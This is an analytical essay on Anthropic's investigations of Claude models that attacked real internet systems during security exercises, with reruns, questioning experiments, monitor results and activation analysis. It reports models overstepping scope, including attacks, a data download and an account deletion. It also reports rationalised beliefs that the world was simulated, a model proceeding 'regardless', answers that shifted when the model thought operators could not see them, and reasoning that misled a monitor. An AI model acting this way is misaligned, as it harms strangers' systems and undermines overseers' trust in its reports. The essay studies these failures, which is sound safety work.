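In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of an exercise. The models had been told that they could not reach anything outside it. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real is not clear evidence of a real one. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended.

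Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on the models' own statements. The company now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way favours carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

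Both reports say the models stuck to their assigned task and pursued no goals beyond it. But the July report says the models attacked because they thought the world was simulated, while the September report says at least one model may have concluded that the world was simulated because that conclusion allowed it to continue.

A model's statements can mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 record when the record included the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when it didn't.

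### Mythos 5 changed its words but not its actions

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of 1,881. At action 81, it wrote that the protection against automated sign-ups on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that publishing the code on the real site would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the date was 2026. It never tested this conclusion systematically. When security companies' scanners installed its code, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

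Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate instances of the model each output the original had received and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the incident, the original had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as simulated 72% of the time and didn't raise the question in the other 27%.

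Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with edited evidence to see how often Mythos 5 would still take the harmful action. The researchers restarted the model at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to publishing the code. In some reruns they added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and in others signs that it was fake.

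At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns when it saw the signs of reality, up from about 11%. But it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, whatever signs it had seen. At action 58, it continued in 74% to 89% of reruns, again with no significant difference. In one rerun, the model wrote that the site looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

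The effect was much larger when the researchers added a line stating plainly that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 never published the code by its original route in these reruns, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish the code instead.

Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop after a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope, but the effect weakened within a few turns. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity influences it more than what it has been told.

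### Interrupting the model with questions

The researchers also cut the record off at various points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. Although evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating, the rate dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the code, around action 1,400.

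The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers but in 27% when the researchers described the exchange as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

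The contradictions show that the model had no settled estimate that its answers reliably expressed. Anthropic goes further, arguing that when two answers contradict each other, at least one of them can't be an honest report of what the model believes. That is too strong, because a person who is challenged may sincerely change her mind between one sentence and the next, even if her reasons are bad.

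Anthropic also found that the model often answered a general question, such as what was going on, differently from a specific one about the internet. In the reruns from actions 58 and 67, only 10% of answers acknowledged possible real effects when the researchers hadn't added any evidence, compared with 88% for other questions at about the same stage. The two sets of questions differed in timing, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but no single percentage shows how strongly the model held its belief.

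### The internal research model investigated and got it wrong

The internal research model more plausibly made an honest mistake. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for it, reached the open internet, and used roughly 50,000 tokens to reason about whether what it had found was real.

The model had mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. The certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back faster than the model thought possible on a real network. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then assumed that the machines near its old target were targets for other contestants, attacked several and got into one. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

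In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism, because the newest of the three models had stopped. The reruns suggest that it stopped by luck. When the researchers restarted the model at the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if whatever made it continue the first time also made it continue later, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

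The model's actions depended closely on the content of its reasoning. When the researchers wrote the start of that reasoning themselves and asserted that the situation was real, the model stopped in every rerun. When they asserted that the internet was simulated, it never stopped, and after a neutral opening it stopped 14% of the time. It also never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one.

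Pressure to finish the task also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible to complete. When they restarted the model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they instead showed it only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it left real systems alone but always began searching for simulated ones to attack.

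### Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After more than 1,800 actions against its intended target, it found the real company's website and wrote that it was real. It then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When asked follow-up questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was a real business, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. Asked what the system was, it gave the highest probability, 47% on average, to the system belonging to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers.

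The model's actions fit this account. It acted against the site in about 69% of reruns without a registration record and 67% with a record for a business that had existed for years. A difference this small is what one would expect if the model already thought the company was real. When the researchers added a notice on the company's system saying that access wasn't permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

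Opus 4.7 seems to have falsely believed it had permission, but it had done very little to justify that belief. In its reasoning, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

An early version of Opus 4.6, whose attack in January 2026 came to light only in August, was similar in this respect. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning. It had also tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely as the others.

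### Is the charge of biased reasoning fair?

The gap between 79% and 1% may not show bias in Mythos 5, because the two figures come from different conditions. Anthropic showed the separate instances each output "in isolation without the preceding context", which suggests that they had not read the instruction that everything was simulated. An instance that had read it could interpret the same output differently without being biased. No experiment gave the separate instances the instruction along with each output, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the instruction.

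The separate instances also had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. This matters less, because the original nearly always chose "simulated" when it took a position. A more serious problem is that outputs from a good simulation might look just as real. If the separate instances would have judged 79% of those to be real too, their verdicts on the genuine outputs are weak evidence of how well they can tell the difference.

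For the internal research model, the comparison was 66% against 31%, with the same weakness regarding the instruction, although here the original model was actively considering whether each piece of evidence was real. When asked, the research model also admitted some bias in every answer. But the question described how it had treated signs of simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, so agreement may have been the easy reply. Still, the question didn't make agreement inevitable, since Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own run.

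Another innocent explanation is that a model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure, because many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated. An agent that starts out thinking it is very likely in a test can reasonably keep that view despite several clues against it, as the billing agent could.

Neither the instruction nor the training habit explains why Mythos 5 acknowledged the danger less and less. Both were present from the start, and later evidence gave it more reason to acknowledge the danger. The rate of acknowledgment also jumped from near zero to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the run a second time to save space. That changed the model's input text but nothing in the outside world. Its answers seem to have depended heavily on what it had already written.

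That bias needn't favour the task. A model that continues in line with its own earlier text would do the same if that text had said everything was real. To show that Mythos 5 was rationalising, one would have to find that its reading of the evidence shifted with what it needed to be true. Anthropic found that it acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%), but the difference is too small to show whether it was rationalising.

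Better evidence comes from simulated exercises that Anthropic built afterwards, in which Mythos 5 could solve the task only by going outside the permitted systems. It did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the computers and the people were real. Its excuse changed with the circumstances, which is consistent with rationalisation. However, the environments were simulated and a language model wrote the human messages, so Mythos 5 had some justification for its suspicions.

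A direct test would show a model the same evidence in two versions of the task, one that lets it give up and one that doesn't. If the model judged the evidence to be real more often when it was free to stop, the need to finish would be distorting its judgement. The experiment with the internal research model makes this worth trying because that model quit readily, but it measured only what the model did, not how it interpreted the evidence.

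Recklessness is easier to establish. In the reruns from action 67, Mythos 5 had the same instruction, training and history in every condition. It noticed the added signs that the environment was real, since it wrote about them, but it continued just as often. Objections to the 79% figure don't affect this result.

The reruns begin partway through a run, so the model may be continuing a pattern already in the record. For reruns of several turns, another Claude model made up the results of the tested model's actions, and these may not have been convincing. Language models also did most of the grading. Because of these limits, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

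### Reading the activations

Anthropic also checked the models' activations for signs that the models doubted what they wrote. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a set of activations into a paragraph describing them. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description of something as real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt. The second tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar text (8.2%).

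These results are suggestive at best. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and its 19% figure means little unless we know how often it would label a convincing simulation "real". Even an accurate description may not capture what the model concluded. Someone reading a novel might represent a house as real within the story, rather than dreamed by a character, without believing that the house exists.

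The tool also described some of the models' answers as building a justification for continuing. It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was in fact arguing that it was in a simulation and would probably have carried on, so the description might only summarise the text. For the internal research model, the same description appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said that it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway, and never reliably in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

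These readings are only correlations, so researchers would have to intervene on the "real" signal to show whether it influenced the attack.

### What outside investigators have found

Anthropic has an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with wide access to records and staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such investigations should establish how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident and what "motives" lay behind its behaviour. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the Claude incidents yet. Its 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

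Another incident provides independent evidence about Mythos 5. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The Obsolete newsletter article *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. It eventually wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued.

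Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this case for AISI using simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems, but they were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

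Explicit warnings sometimes failed in this incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to say that real people could be harmed, the rate at which it went ahead fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The plain statement that stopped Mythos 5 in the PyPI case also came before it had committed itself. The two sets of reruns suggest that the timing of a warning matters as much as its clarity.

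### What would it mean for Mythos 5 to believe it?

When a person believes something, her words, her actions and the inferences she draws from it usually agree. In Mythos 5 they did not, and it is hard to say which of the three we should use to judge what it believed.

The model may have believed that the world was simulated. This would explain why it stopped when told plainly that the world was real, and why it sometimes looked for a simulated site instead. If it had already known the world was real, the statement should have told it nothing new. But someone making excuses may also stop when they can no longer maintain the excuse, so the result doesn't rule out rationalisation.

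Perhaps the model knew the internet was real and lied. The private notes and the activation readings are almost the only evidence for this, and the notes could have worked simply by hinting that there was something to confess. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

The model's actions were consistent with its knowing that the internet was real, as Anthropic remarks, but nearly all of them were equally consistent with its thinking that the internet was a good copy. Five times, Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would work either way. For interpretationists, who attribute whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of behaviour, such actions can't settle which it believed. The reruns can, because they change the evidence. Their results fit a model that was unsure whether its surroundings were real and would go ahead unless it was almost certain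 that they were.

On this reading, the model's belief is much less puzzling. An actor who notices that a cartridge looks live, says so, and pulls the trigger anyway may sincerely think it is probably a dummy. He is still to blame, because he shouldn't take even a small chance of shooting someone. The July report treated the models' beliefs as if they would settle whether the models had behaved acceptably, but for Mythos 5 they wouldn't. The model itself estimated a 5% chance that the targets were real, and that was enough to make the attack unjustifiable, because a flag in an exercise isn't worth that chance of breaking into strangers' computers.

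Uncertainty and recklessness don't explain why the model's acknowledgement of danger faded as the evidence grew. A representationalist, who thinks that a belief is an internal state with the right role in producing behaviour, could suggest that Mythos 5 had more than one such state. One might have registered that a page looked real while another, sustained by the model's own earlier text, controlled what it wrote about simulations. This is possible, since models combine mechanisms of very different quality when they add numbers, but the activation readings are too weak to establish it. If it is right, there may be no single answer to what Mythos 5 believed, only answers about what it would write, what it would say to a particular questioner and what it would do.

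The internal research model said it was in a replica, had looked into whether it was, and mostly acted as if it was. This is about as close as current evidence can come to showing a sincere false belief in a language model. The main reason for doubt is how the model behaved after it recognised the company. As far as one can tell, Opus 4.7 believed it was attacking a real company with permission, and it would have given up that belief if anyone had asked a second question about it.

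The engineer with the billing agent needs a different remedy in each case. If the agent charges customers because it mistakes the live system for a copy, clearer labels should prevent the error. If it assumes that it has permission, she needs to state what it may not touch. If it would run the command despite a real chance that the system is live, clearer labels will help only when they leave no doubt. She could test for this last case by disconnecting the payment service, telling the agent that there is a one-in-ten chance that the system is live, and seeing whether it asks before it tries to charge anyone.
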